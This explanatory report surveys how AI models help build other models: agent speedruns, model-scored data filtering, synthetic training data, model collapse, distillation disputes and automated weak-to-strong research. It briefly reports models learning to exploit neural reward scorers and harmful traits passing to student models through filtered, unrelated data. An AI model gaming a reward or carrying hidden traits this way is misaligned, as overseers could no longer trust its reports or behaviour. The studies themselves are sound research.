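Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research*, a larger experiment later in 2026, tested 18 models without internet access. They started from a baseline of 3,290 steps, and the best human entry at the time took 2,600. Claude Fable 5 did best, reaching 2,726 steps after almost nine days. That closed 82% of the gap to the human record, while GPT-5.5 closed 8%. These are best cases, because Prime Intellect usually started at least three runs per model and continued the most promising one.

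The stronger models differed from the weaker ones mainly in how they ran experiments. They repeated borderline tests, went back to rejected ideas after the rest of the program had changed, and removed parts that no longer helped. Weaker models often dropped an idea after one bad run, even when their own bug had caused it. No run produced a fundamentally new method. The agents had no internet access, so they couldn't look up the human solutions, but they may have remembered similar ones from training.

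### From a two-minute run to frontier training

The speedrun suits agents because they get a clear result quickly. Training takes less than two minutes, and an agent can repeat it as often as its budget allows. METR notes that at a leading laboratory, the effect of a change to pre-training may become clear only after millions of dollars of computing. An agent that depends on trying hundreds of small variations can't work at that cost.

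METR's pre-release tests of Claude Mythos 5.1 included Budget NanoGPT, a constrained version of the speedrun, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026). Mythos 5.1 did markedly better on it than Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 5, and METR took this as a sign that some skills relevant to AI research were improving faster than the earlier trend. However, the system card gives no scores, and METR thought it plausible that Anthropic had trained the models specifically for similar tasks.

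Mythos 5.1 remained below expert level on two tests that required more judgement, one on open-ended research and one on conceptual arguments. METR expects this weakness to matter more in AI research than in the speedrun, because researchers often have to decide which experiment is worth running before they have the resources to run it.

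## Training data filtered by models

The NanoGPT speedrun fixes the training text, but companies that build models for real use can choose theirs, and that choice may matter more than the code. Meng, Srikanth and colleagues (2026) note in *AutoData* that one change of dataset cut by 27% the time Karpathy's nanochat project needs to match GPT-2. His agent's first 20 code changes had cut that time by 11%.

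Language models now help choose training text. Typically, a large model scores a small sample of web pages, and a much smaller program learns to predict those scores and then filters the remaining pages.

### Why developers discard most web text

Most text for pre-training comes from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. Much of it is menus, advertisements, gibberish and copies of other pages. Training on the whole archive would also be too expensive. The part collected before 2023 holds about 240 trillion tokens, while the largest Llama 3 model, which Meta released in 2024, trained on 15.6 trillion. Because computing power is limited, each bad page used in training takes the place of a better one.

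Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (2024), at Hugging Face, describe a typical clean-up in *The FineWeb Datasets*. They took 96 snapshots of Common Crawl and removed adult sites, text in other languages and very repetitive pages, which left 36 trillion tokens. Removing near-copies within each snapshot left 20 trillion. More rules, such as one against pages where few lines end in punctuation, cut this to 15 trillion, which the team released as FineWeb.

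Stricter cleaning isn't always better. When the team removed near-copies across all the snapshots at once, models trained on the result hardly improved. In one old snapshot, the 10% of text they kept was worse than the 90% they had removed, with more advertisements and incoherent lists of keywords.

### FineWeb-Edu

The same team then made FineWeb-Edu, a smaller dataset of educational pages. They used Llama-3-70B-Instruct, a Meta model with 70 billion parameters, to score 460,000 FineWeb pages from 0 to 5. The prompt awards one point for each of five criteria. A page gets the first point for any basic information on an educational topic, even if the page also contains advertisements. The third point requires coherent text that introduces ideas from a school curriculum, and the fifth requires a page perfectly suited to teaching children. The team focused the prompt on school-level knowledge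 because the model might otherwise favour research abstracts.

Scoring every page this way would have taken too much computation. A model does about two arithmetic operations per parameter for each token it reads, so reading 15 trillion tokens would take Llama about 2.1 × 10²⁴ operations, or almost 600,000 hours on one H100 chip at full speed.

To reduce the computation, the team used a small existing model to turn each page into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. They then fitted a linear formula to 410,000 of the scored pages to predict Llama's score from those numbers. Filtering all of FineWeb this way took 6,000 H100 hours, about a hundredth of what scoring every page with Llama would have taken.

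The team kept pages with a predicted score of at least 3. On the other 50,000 scored pages, this rule had an F1 score of 82%. F1 combines the share of the formula's picks that Llama had also picked with the share of Llama's picks that the formula found. It measures agreement with Llama and doesn't show that the pages are good for training.

The threshold of 3 left 1.3 trillion tokens, about 9% of FineWeb. A threshold of 2 would have kept 5.4 trillion, according to *GneissWeb* (2025). The team trained small models on data filtered at different thresholds and chose 3 because it gave the best balance between scores on knowledge and reasoning tests and scores on other tests, such as HellaSwag, where a model picks the most sensible continuation of a passage.

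For the main comparison, the researchers trained models of 1.71 billion parameters on 350 billion tokens each, changing only the dataset. With FineWeb-Edu instead of FineWeb, accuracy rose from 33% to 37% on MMLU, which consists of multiple-choice exam questions, and from 46% to 57% on ARC, which consists of school science questions. Guessing scores 25% on MMLU, so the margin over chance rose by half, from 8 points to 12.

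Llama's contribution was scoring the pages, which would have taken one person about four years at a minute per page. People wrote the criteria and chose the threshold. Penedo and colleagues treated Llama's scores as correct and didn't compare them with human ones, so nobody knows whether human scores would have produced a better dataset.

Filtering doesn't require a language model to score the text either. DCLM-Baseline, another well-known dataset from 2024, was filtered with a very simple classifier. Its developers trained the classifier to tell ordinary web text from popular Reddit explanations and examples of instructions with answers, and in their tests it beat direct scoring by a language model. But it is unclear what such classifiers measure. *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* (2025) reports that they give extra weight to the good examples that look least like ordinary web text, which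 isn't quite the same as measuring quality.

### Filters in later models

Meta had already used a similar method to build Llama 3. According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta described its quality requirements to Llama 2 and had it judge which web pages met them. Meta then trained DistilRoberta, a much smaller model, on those labels to score the rest. Other classifiers trained on Llama 2's labels identified pages with code, mathematics and scientific reasoning, and a classifier based on Llama 2 ranked pages in other languages.

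Llama 2 helped choose the training text for Llama 3, which then helped choose the text for the FineWeb-Edu dataset. *The Lucie-7B LLM and the Lucie Training Dataset* (2025) lists FineWeb-Edu among the training data of an open multilingual model. *Gaperon* (2025), which presents a set of English and French models, repeats the method with labels from Llama 3.1.

This is better evidence of use in later models than exists for most automated searches. The size of the effect is less clear, because Meta credits Llama 3's gains mainly to better and more varied data and to larger scale, and gives no separate figure for Llama 2's labels. Cost also limits how much filtering language models can do. *MiniCPM4* (2025) uses a simple word-based classifier because classifiers built on language models cost much more to run.

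### Gains as computing power saved

The *compute multiplier* makes it easier to compare a four-point gain on MMLU with the speedup from a faster kernel. It is the amount of computation needed to reach a given score with the old data, divided by the amount needed with the new data. Training takes about six operations per parameter per token, so for two models of the same size, the multiplier is the ratio of their training tokens.

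The model trained on FineWeb-Edu reached 33.6% on MMLU after 38 billion tokens. A model trained on Matrix, the next best public dataset on this test, needed about 300 billion, or about 7.9 times as many. The saving against FineWeb itself was at least as large, since FineWeb had only reached 33% after 350 billion tokens. But this is a single test, and small models improve on it so slowly that a small gain in score corresponds to a lot of computing power.

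For *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025), researchers at Apple trained more than 500 models of different sizes and fitted curves of score against computing power on ten tests. Their filter, BETR, ranks web pages by their similarity to practice questions from the tests. Models trained on the filtered text needed only 21% of the computing power to reach the same scores as models trained on the unfiltered text, a multiplier of about 4.7×. Compared with filters that were already strong, the multiplier was 1.8–2.8×.

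The smaller range is a better guide to what leading laboratories might gain, since they already filter their data. The multiplier depends even more on the test than on the baseline. Compared with no filter, BETR's multiplier ranged from 1.8× on Winogrande (a test of identifying what a pronoun refers to) to 10.4× on easy science questions.

### DataRater

FineWeb-Edu's developers guessed that training on educational pages would produce a better model, then tested the guess. Calian, Farquhar and colleagues (2025), at Google DeepMind, tried to avoid such guesses with *DataRater*, a small network that learns to identify valuable text from its effect on training.

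The network gives each piece of text $x_i$ in a batch a rating $\phi(x_i)$, which determines its weight in training:

$$w_i=\frac{e^{\phi(x_i)}}{\sum_j e^{\phi(x_j)}}.$$

In a batch of two texts rated 2 and 0, the first would get 88% of the weight. A language model with 400 million parameters takes two training steps on the weighted text, and the researchers measure its prediction error on text they held back. They work backwards through both steps, as the DiscoRL researchers did with game rewards. They adjust the DataRater to reduce the error, and repeat the process. The finished DataRater removes the lowest-rated text from each batch.

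The best share of the data to remove was 75% for the Pile (a mixed collection with little filtering), 50% for a lightly cleaned set of web pages, and 10% for C4 (a much cleaner version of that set). At best, a model with one billion parameters matched its baseline with 46.6% less computing power, even counting the computation used to rate the text. This is a multiplier of about 1.9×.

Building the DataRater took another 58.4% of the compute used in one such training run. That is more compute than the DataRater would save on a single model, but it would save 93.2% of a run across two models, which more than makes up for the compute used to build it.

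The savings were largest where people had cleaned the data least. On C4, the average improvement was minor, and the largest model's error on Wikipedia rose slightly. Much of what the DataRater rated lowest was obvious junk, such as garbled characters, scanning errors and private encryption keys. Calian and colleagues don't report that Google used the DataRater to train a Gemini model.

### Recipes designed by agents

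In *AutoData*, an agent writes the whole program that selects the training data. Meng and colleagues, at the University of Amsterdam and the company Weco AI, gave it ClimbMix, a 400-billion-token dataset from NVIDIA. The agent could use facts about each document, such as its length, topic, how repetitive it is and how easily a small model predicts it. Each program selected about 2.6% of the documents. An evaluator then trained four copies of a 125-million-parameter model on a sample of those documents for about ten minutes, and the agent used the resulting score to write its next program.

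GPT-5.5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7 wrote a total of 1,200 programs. One of the two winning programs fills a third of its quota at random to keep the text varied. It then takes the remaining candidates in groups of three and keeps one from each, usually the highest-scoring. Predictable text scores higher, but predictability counts for less if the text is repetitive, because boilerplate is predictable too.

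The researchers scored one winner on how well the model predicted held-out text and the other on how well it answered questions, then trained larger models with both. The table gives prediction error in bits per byte. RegMix, which searches for the best mix of topics, was the strongest human-designed method in the comparison.

| Parameters | Random choice | Agent, tuned on prediction | Agent, tuned on questions | RegMix |
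|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 125 million | 0.9484 | 0.9475 | 0.9529 | 0.9550 |
| 286 million | 0.8477 | 0.8473 | 0.8474 | 0.8529 |
| 537 million | 0.7806 | 0.7802 | 0.7791 | 0.7848 |
| 897 million | 0.7346 | 0.7349 | 0.7334 | 0.7401 |
| 1.3 billion | 0.7055 | 0.7065 | 0.7064 | 0.7124 |

The agents and random document selection both beat RegMix. NVIDIA had already filtered ClimbMix heavily, and the human-designed methods made it worse. The agents' best gain over random selection was about 0.2%, and it disappeared at 1.3 billion parameters. The recipe tuned on questions had the highest question-answering score at that size, but the difference was not statistically significant. Replacing FineWeb-Edu with ClimbMix produced the much larger 27% gain in nanochat. People designed ClimbMix's pipeline, although part of it is an automated search over mixtures, as *Decouple Searching from Training* (2026)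 describes.

Agents have done better when they could test their choices on the final task. In *Can Generalist Agents Automate Data Curation?* (2026), agents picked 10,000 of 665,000 examples to post-train LLaVA-1.5, a model that answers questions about images. Within ten rounds, they matched or beat published human-designed methods. Each round takes little compute because the model is already pre-trained and trains on only 10,000 examples.

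Some systems can search for a filter without training a model. *MetaCurate* (2026) describes one that filters records of coding agents at work. Keeping only the successful attempts would preserve lucky fixes with poor reasoning and lose good reasoning that ended in failure, so the system revises its filter until its rankings agree with another model's judgments of which record is more useful for training. The result therefore depends on those judgments being right.

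The agents in *LLM Agents for Automated Post-Training via Structured Recipe Optimization* (2026) also choose the data sources and processing steps, which can include having wrong answers rewritten. DeepSeek-V4-Flash designed different recipes for two sizes of the same Qwen3 model.

### What FineWeb-Edu lost

Penedo and colleagues also measured how well their two models predicted other kinds of text. On Wikipedia's mathematics pages, perplexity improved from 12.7 with FineWeb to 9.9 with FineWeb-Edu. But it worsened from 247 to 575 on tweets in African American English, from 99 to 192 on tweets by white Americans, and from 24 to 30 on Reddit posts. The filter also cut the share of pages about business, entertainment and travel.

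A developer who chooses a filter by its scores on knowledge tests such as MMLU may not notice that the model has become worse at informal speech, because those tests don't measure it.

The Apple researchers found a similar trade-off. When BETR targeted the ten main tests, its model scored highest on them but averaged 44.2% on 39 other tests, below DCLM-Baseline's 46.3%. When BETR targeted the 39 tests, its model averaged 46.4% on those and still matched or beat the baselines on the original ten. Targeting many different tests seems to avoid most of the loss on other tests.

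### Larger models and repeated text

A strict filter can leave too little text to train a large model. *Datasets, Documents, and Repetitions* (2025) cites an earlier finding that developers can repeat a dataset about four times before the benefit falls off significantly. Four passes over FineWeb-Edu come to 5.2 trillion tokens, but the largest Llama 3 model would have needed 12 passes over it to match the amount of text it was trained on.

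When a model trains long enough to see the selected examples many times, more varied text becomes more useful than higher-quality text. *Scaling Laws for Data Filtering* (2024) shows the same effect in models trained on captioned images. Keeping only the best 10% of the data helped in short training runs, but unfiltered data did better in long ones, after the model had seen each selected example about 32 times.

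The best filter also seems to become less strict as models grow, even without repetition. BETR worked best when it kept the top 3% of text for a training run of 10²⁰ operations and the top 30% for a run of 10²³. Calian and colleagues, however, found that the best share to discard stayed the same from 50 million to one billion parameters. Their largest runs used only about 1.5 × 10²⁰ operations, so they may have been too small to show the change.

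*A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto, 2026) compared models trained for many passes on a 670-million-token sample of Common Crawl with models trained the same way on five filtered versions of it. Filtering helped the smallest models, but models with 330 million or more parameters eventually did better when trained on the unfiltered sample than on any filtered version. Large models even gained from extra pages with the words in random order, perhaps because such pages still show which words occur together.

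Mohri and colleagues still expect filtering to matter while computing power is the bottleneck. They predict that, for the whole archive, unfiltered text would outperform filtered text once training reaches about 10³⁰ operations, some 2,000 times their estimate for the largest current training runs. The prediction is a long extrapolation, since their largest sample was 24,000 times smaller than the archive.

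*Decouple Searching from Training* warns that tiny test models are also unreliable guides for choosing mathematics and code data, because they are trained too briefly to learn these skills. Even a fairly large test model can mislead. When Meta's developers added practice problems from two mathematics tests late in training, the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3's scores on those tests rose by 24.0% and 6.4%, but the 405-billion-parameter model's improvement was negligible.

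## Training data written by models

The filters behind FineWeb-Edu and Llama 3 choose among existing pages. Models also write training data, and developers now use this synthetic data from pre-training through the last round of reinforcement learning. How a model can learn anything new from text that a model wrote depends on what else goes into the process, which may be human examples, written principles, real documents or a test that catches wrong answers.

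### Instructions and answers

A model that has only been pre-trained just continues text. When researchers gave GPT-3 an instruction, it usually wrote something irrelevant and repetitive and failed to stop. The standard fix was to pay people to write thousands of instructions with good answers. In *Self-Instruct*, Wang, Kordi and colleagues (2022) had GPT-3 write the instructions and answers instead.

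The researchers started with a pool of 175 tasks they had written themselves. At each step, their software showed GPT-3 eight instructions from the pool, six written by people and two by GPT-3, and GPT-3 added new ones. GPT-3 then wrote an input and an answer for each new instruction. For classification tasks it wrote the answer first, because when it wrote the input first, most inputs fit the same answer. In a task about spotting grammatical errors, for example, most of its sentences had none. A filter dropped any new instruction that overlapped too much with an existing one, and the rest joined the pool.

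"Self-Instruct: Aligning Language Models with Self-Generated Instructions" used GPT-3 to generate 52,445 instructions with 82,439 examples. One of the researchers checked 200 instructions and found that 92% made sense, but only 58% had an acceptable answer. Training GPT-3 on this data still raised its score on 119 unfamiliar tasks from 6.8 to 39.9, measured by word overlap with reference answers. A version of OpenAI's InstructGPT, trained with human labels, scored 40.8. The errors probably did little harm because the examples mainly taught GPT-3 what an instruction and an answer look like, and it already had much of the knowledge it needed.

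### Criticism against written principles

Developers used to make models less harmful by having people compare tens of thousands of pairs of answers. *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022) replaced those comparisons with roughly ten written principles and a model that applies them.

Researchers at Anthropic first gave a helpful model prompts that people had written to provoke harmful answers. In the paper's example, a user wants to get into a neighbour's wifi and the model recommends an app. The software then prompts the model to identify what is harmful in its answer, and the model replies that this would invade the neighbour's privacy and might be illegal. When prompted to rewrite the answer, the model advises against hacking the wifi. The cycle can run several times, with a randomly chosen principle each time. The researchers then trained the model on the original prompts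 and the revised answers.

In the second stage, the newly trained model writes two answers to each harmful prompt, and a model picks the one that better fits a principle. These choices train a preference model to score answers, and reinforcement learning uses the scores as the reward. People still supply the comparisons for helpfulness.

Crowdworkers preferred the resulting model to earlier models trained on human judgements of harm. Some of that preference may come from a change in instructions. The earlier workers had rewarded evasive answers, while the new ones were told to prefer the less evasive of two equally harmless answers. The method is also limited by the model's ability to recognise harm, though Bai and colleagues found that larger models were better at this.

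### Rewritten web pages

*Rephrasing the Web* (2024) describes using a model to rewrite web pages as pre-training data. The model rewrites each page in one of four styles: simple enough for a toddler, similar to Wikipedia, terse and difficult, or question-and-answer. The researchers mixed the rewritten text with the original pages in equal amounts so that a model trained on both could still handle typos and bad grammar.

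*Kimi K2* (Kimi Team, 2025) describes how Moonshot AI, a Chinese company, used rewritten training data for a model with a trillion parameters. The company's software splits a long document into pieces, has a model rewrite them in order with the surrounding text as context, and rejoins them. It then checks that the new version means the same as the original. The model rewrites mathematical documents as study notes.

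Moonshot compared repeating training text with rewriting it, using an early version of K2 and SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. After ten passes over the original text, the model answered 23.76% of the questions correctly. Ten passes over one rewritten version gave 27.39%, and one pass over each of ten versions gave 28.94%. About 70% of the gain came from the first rewrite. Moonshot rewrote its other large collections at most twice. It doesn't say how much of K2's 15.5 trillion training tokens were rewritten text.

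Seeing a fact worded in several ways makes it easier for a model to learn, whereas repeating the same page can teach the model the page's wording. However, the model that rewrites the pages can add mistakes. *RePro* (2025) trains this rewriter by reinforcement learning, with rewards for quality and for staying close to the original in meaning, structure and length. *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* (2026) systematically compares combinations of rewriter and prompt by training a new model on 21 billion tokens for each, then uses the best combination to write a dataset of 486 billion tokens.

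### Phi-4's gains in reasoning and losses in knowledge

Microsoft has relied on model-written training data more than most developers. It trained a small model, phi-1.5, almost entirely on synthetic text, including about 20 billion new tokens in the style of textbooks (*Textbooks Are All You Need II*, 2023). *Phi-4 Technical Report* (Abdin, Eldan and colleagues, 2024) describes a 14-billion-parameter successor, for which models wrote 50 kinds of data totaling about 400 billion tokens. Nearly every kind starts from real material. For example, a model might turn the reasoning in a scientific paper into a question and answer, or write the instruction that would have led to an existing piece of code.

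Synthetic text made up 40% of Phi-4's pre-training, rewritten web pages 15%, and ordinary web pages another 15%. The rest was code, books and academic papers. Phi-4 went through the synthetic text almost 14 times and the ordinary web pages 1.2 times.

Microsoft trained 13-billion-parameter models without any ordinary web pages to see whether it needed them. The table shows the differences, in percentage points, between these models and the earlier phi-3-medium, which was trained on both web and synthetic text.

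| Training data | Coding (HumanEval) | Mathematics (MATH) | Trivia (TriviaQA) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Synthetic only | +12.1 | +4.9 | −14.8 |
| Synthetic and rewritten pages | +13.3 | +8.1 | −7.7 |

The finished Phi-4 shows the same split between mathematics and factual recall. It scored 80.4% on MATH, compared with 74.6% for GPT-4o, the OpenAI model that Microsoft calls its teacher. On SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, it scored 3.0%, compared with 39.4% for GPT-4o. The mathematics result doesn't seem to come from leaked test questions, because Phi-4 also did well on contests held after Microsoft had finished collecting its data.

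A model trained on another model's outputs can outscore that model if the training data includes only the better outputs. For many questions, Microsoft generated several answers and kept the most common one. It dropped questions as too easy if all the answers agreed, and as too hard or unclear if none did. A majority vote is a weak test because a model can make the same mistake repeatedly. Stronger tests are often available for mathematics and code.

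### Solutions that pass a check

Suppose a model solves a certain problem 10% of the time, and a program can tell whether its answer is right. If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$, the chance of at least one success in $n$ attempts is

$$1-(1-p)^n.$$

If a model has a chance $p=0.1$ of solving a problem on each of $n=16$ independent attempts, the chance that at least one succeeds is $1-0.9^{16}$, or about 81%. The model can then train on the correct solution as if an expert had supplied it. On a harder problem with $p=0.01$, the chance falls to 15%, and a model that never succeeds gets no correct solutions to train on.

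The new information comes from the checker. Give the model 1,000 such problems, and it will write 16,000 solutions, of which about 1,600 are right. If it trains on all 16,000, right and wrong solutions appear in the proportions it already produces. Writing $p(y)$ for the probability that the model writes solution $y$, the average push on its parameters is zero:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim p}\left[\nabla\log p(y)\right]=\sum_y\nabla p(y)=\nabla 1=0.$$

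If the model trains on only the 1,600 solutions the checker keeps, correct solutions are ten times as common in its training data as in its own output, so training makes it more likely to produce them. Selecting the correct tenth of the output provides $\log_2 10$, or about 3.3, bits of information for each solution kept.

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* reports that training on code written by Meta's 405-billion-parameter model improved the two smaller models, but that training the largest model on its own output didn't help and could make it worse. Its output did help after Meta ran and tested the generated code and had the model fix the errors. In all, Meta used over 2.7 million synthetic coding examples in Llama 3's post-training.

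The best-documented case is *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025). The Chinese company DeepSeek started with a pre-trained model and had it write 16 solutions to each question. A program compared the final answers with known ones or, when the solution was code, ran it against tests. Reinforcement learning then made the model more likely to produce solutions like those that passed. Its score on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics contest, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, but its reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese.

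DeepSeek fixed this with further training, partly on examples that people had helped to rewrite. It then sampled several solutions per question from the improved model and kept only the correct, readable ones. This gave about 600,000 reasoning examples, and DeepSeek added 200,000 on writing, translation and other tasks. The average lengths in the paper imply a total of about 4.3 billion tokens, or 0.03% of the amount used in pre-training.

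Models also helped build the checker. For about 7,650 programming-contest problems without public test cases, an earlier DeepSeek model wrote programs that generated tests. DeepSeek discarded any test that a known correct solution failed, then chose tests that exposed known wrong solutions. Past contestants had written those solutions, so the process still depended on human work.

Even a small flaw in the checker matters when most attempts are wrong. If the model is right 10% of the time and the checker passes every correct solution and 5% of wrong ones, 14.5% of solutions pass, and almost a third of those are wrong. DeepSeek left mathematical proofs out of its reinforcement learning because a program can't easily tell whether they are correct. It also avoided using a neural network to score reasoning, since models learned to exploit such scores.

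DeepSeek also used the 800,000 examples to train Qwen and Llama models with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) recounts a comparison in which a 32-billion-parameter model trained on R1's solutions scored 72.6% on AIME, while one trained directly with large-scale reinforcement learning scored 47.0%. A smaller model probably finds too few correct solutions on its own for the checker to select. Other companies soon copied the method. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) names Alibaba's larger Qwen 3 models and Xiaomi's MiMo 7B as examples.

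### Practice tasks for agents

The web contains few records of people using software step by step to finish a job, so Moonshot generated such records for Kimi K2. Its pipeline creates tools, agents, tasks and demonstrations of the agents using the tools to complete the tasks, in both simulated and real environments. With a simulated airline, for example, an agent can practise changing a booking thousands of times without affecting a passenger. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that developers often have one agent propose a task, another carry it out and a third criticise the result. *Unlocking Implicit Experience* (2026) instead converts ordinary text into examples of tool use, which avoids the need for a fixed list of tools.

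*Mock Worlds, Real Skills* (2026) reviews reports on five model families, including Kimi K2, DeepSeek V3.2 and MiniMax M2, and concludes that synthetic data is the core of their reinforcement learning for agents. None of the developers released that data or described in detail how they made it, so outsiders can't tell how much it contributed.

The 2026 K2-Horizon models, which are unrelated to Kimi K2, are better documented. *K2-Horizon* reports that using the newly released Kimi K3 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash to write post-training tasks and demonstrations improved the results. Many of the pipelines don't check the final answer. The K2 Team instead relies on variety and on real source material, such as 1.3 million office documents it found in code repositories. This is consistent with the argument about checkers, because a model can learn from a stronger model's unchecked work, as Llama 3's smaller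 versions did, and real documents add facts that neither model has to invent.

The Korean developer SKT made a similar choice for A.X K2, also released in 2026. According to *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026), stronger open models and SKT's own models wrote new text for A.X K2's 8.2 trillion tokens of pre-training data, and SKT substantially raised the share devoted to agents and software engineering.

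### Model collapse and the best mixture

If each generation of models trains on the previous generation's output, errors could build up. Shumailov and colleagues tested this in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (2024). They trained a small language model on Wikipedia text, used it to generate a new dataset of the same size, trained the next model on that, and repeated the process. The later models got steadily worse at predicting real text, and some of their output became repetitive nonsense.

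When each model is trained on the previous model's output, rare content disappears first. For example, if a word occurs in one document in a thousand, there is a 37% chance that none of the 1,000 documents a model writes will contain it. If the word is missing, a successor trained only on those documents can't learn it, and neither can any later model. Common words survive, so each generation's text is less varied than the last.

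But developers usually keep their real data. In Shumailov's own experiment, keeping 10% of the original text made the decline much smaller. Gerstgrasser and colleagues argued in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024) that collapse comes from replacing real data with synthetic data, and that adding synthetic data to the real data avoids it. They proved that, in a simple statistical model, replacement makes the error grow in proportion to the number of generations, while keeping every generation's data limits the error to about 1.64 times its starting value. Their experiments with small language models showed the same pattern. These results suggest that developers can avoid collapse, but they don't show that synthetic data improves a model.

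*Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025) puts the best share of rewritten web text in training data at about 30%. Given enough data, models trained on a mix with one-third rewritten text reached the same prediction error 5 to 10 times as fast as models trained on ordinary web text alone. Training on rewritten text alone was no faster than training on ordinary web text. The best share of textbook-style text was lower, often under 5% in small runs.

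The best share of synthetic data also seems to depend on model size. In *Synthetic bootstrapped pretraining* (2025), a 3-billion-parameter model did best on nearly every test when 12.5% of its one trillion training tokens were synthetic. In *Continually self-improving AI* (2026), a 6-billion-parameter model did best at 25%, but this was the largest share the researchers tried at that size, so the optimum may be higher.

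These figures are well below Phi-4's 55%, probably in part because Phi-4 learned from a much stronger model. Both papers note that distillation studies often favour purely synthetic text. The best share of synthetic text also depends on what is being tested. In Microsoft's tests, a mixture with more synthetic text scored 0.8 points higher on average than the one Microsoft chose for Phi-4, but 3 points lower on trivia.

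### Distillation across companies

Distillation from another company's model dates from the start of the chatbot boom. *Principle-Driven Self-Alignment of Language Models from Scratch with Minimal Human Supervision* (2023) cites Alpaca, an early open model whose developers followed the Self-Instruct method but took the answers from an OpenAI model. The practice is legal in itself, though OpenAI and Anthropic restrict the use of their models' output to build competitors.

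In September 2026, the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI accused the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of distilling American models on an industrial scale (*China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies*, 2026). The agencies allege that the companies extracted billions of tokens, partly through resellers that hid the source of the requests, and that distillation is at the core of how they develop models. Moonshot, for example, allegedly used Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. The agencies also call DeepSeek's published training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it leaves out the cost of the distilled data.

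Anthropic had earlier accused three Chinese laboratories of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold 16 million exchanges with Claude, according to CNN's *US claims Chinese AI firms are carrying out ‘industrial-scale’ theft*. China rejects the accusations. Its commerce ministry replied that American companies had extensively distilled Chinese models, according to ITPro's *What is AI distillation?*.

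Sources disagree about how much distillation has helped Chinese models narrow the gap with US models. In *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, a November 2026 Reuters report carried by The Straits Times, a US official said that Washington considers distillation the main reason. Two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several, alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

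A few billion tokens of data is enough to matter. R1's whole set of 800,000 examples was only about 4.3 billion tokens, though that is negligible next to the trillions used in pre-training. The distilled 32-billion-parameter model's 26-point advantage also shows how much a good teacher model can contribute.

Other evidence points to a smaller role. The agencies' list of models used for R1 and V3 includes GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out months after R1's release in January 2025, so they can't have helped train the original version. R1's main gain came from reinforcement learning with checked answers. DeepSeek says it didn't deliberately add OpenAI's output to the pre-training data, though it acknowledges that the web pages it collected contained many answers written by OpenAI's models. Moonshot reports in *Kimi K3* (2026) that K3 uses scale about 2.5 times as efficiently as K2,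 and attributes this to a new architecture and to better training and data recipes. Nobody has published a comparison of one of these models trained with and without the American data, so the size of the effect is unknown.

### Traits passed on through unrelated data

A student model can also pick up traits from its teacher that nobody can see in the training data. In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud and colleagues (2025) instructed a model to love owls and had it write only sequences of numbers. They then trained a copy of the original model on those numbers. The copy named the owl as its favourite animal about 60% of the time, up from 12% before training. Harmful tendencies spread the same way, even through mathematics solutions that the researchers had filtered to remove wrong answers.

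The effect largely vanished when the teacher and student came from different base models. Two copies of a model start with the same parameters, so a small change that makes one imitate the other's numbers also tends to make it more like the other in unrelated ways. A company should therefore face less of this risk when it distills a rival's model than when it distills its own. DeepSeek's R1, for instance, started from DeepSeek-V3-Base, as did the model that generated its 600,000 reasoning examples.

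## Agents that design and run experiments

In April 2026, Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* described a team of Claude agents that made much more progress than two human researchers had on the problem of getting a stronger model to learn from a weaker model's output. Safety researchers study this reversal of the usual arrangement because people may one day have to supervise AI systems more capable than they are. Unlike Karpathy's autoresearch agent, which started with a working training program and looked for improvements to it, the Claude agents started with an open question and had to come up with methods as well as test them.

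### A weak teacher and a strong student

When a small model labels training examples, often wrongly, a larger model that learns from those labels may copy the mistakes. But the larger model may already be capable enough to avoid some of them and perform better than the small model. The research question is how to train the larger model to achieve that better performance.

Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, used a teacher with 0.5 billion parameters and a student with 4 billion, both from Alibaba's Qwen family. The models had to predict which of two chatbot answers people preferred. The measure of success is the share of the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

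$$\text{PGR}=\frac{\text{student}-\text{teacher}}{\text{ceiling}-\text{teacher}}$$

The ceiling is the accuracy the student reaches when it trains on correct labels. Suppose the teacher is right 60% of the time and the ceiling is 80%. A student that is right 64.6% of the time then has a PGR of 0.23, and one that is right 79.4% of the time has a PGR of 0.97.

Two researchers spent seven days tuning four published methods, and their best score for performance gap recovered (PGR) was 0.23. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then worked in parallel for five days, or 800 hours in total, and reached 0.97. The agents cost about $18,000 in model fees and computing.

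The people only tuned existing methods, so 0.23 measures how well those methods work, not how far two people could get by inventing new ones. The agents also put in about seven times as many hours, if the people worked eight-hour days. The costs were closer, since the two people's time would have cost about $17,000 at $150 an hour, the rate METR used for the speedrun. Neither cost figure includes the time people spent building the test environment.

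### What the agents did and what people supplied

Each agent worked in its own sandbox, an isolated computing environment. The agent chose ideas, wrote code, trained models and sent predictions to a server, which returned a PGR. The agents posted their findings to a shared forum and could download one another's code.

People chose the problem, the measure, the models and the data. They also supplied training code, working versions of the baseline methods, and a different starting direction for each agent, such as reweighting the training data. These directions were vague but helped a lot. Without them, the agents soon settled on similar ideas and reached only about three times the human score. More detailed instructions made the results worse. When the researchers prescribed a fixed sequence of steps, the agents rushed from a plan to a full experiment, instead of running a small test first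 as they usually did on their own.

Some of the agents' methods were simple. One method trained the student on the half of the examples where the teacher was most confident, then on all of them with a lower learning rate. Its PGR was 0.68.

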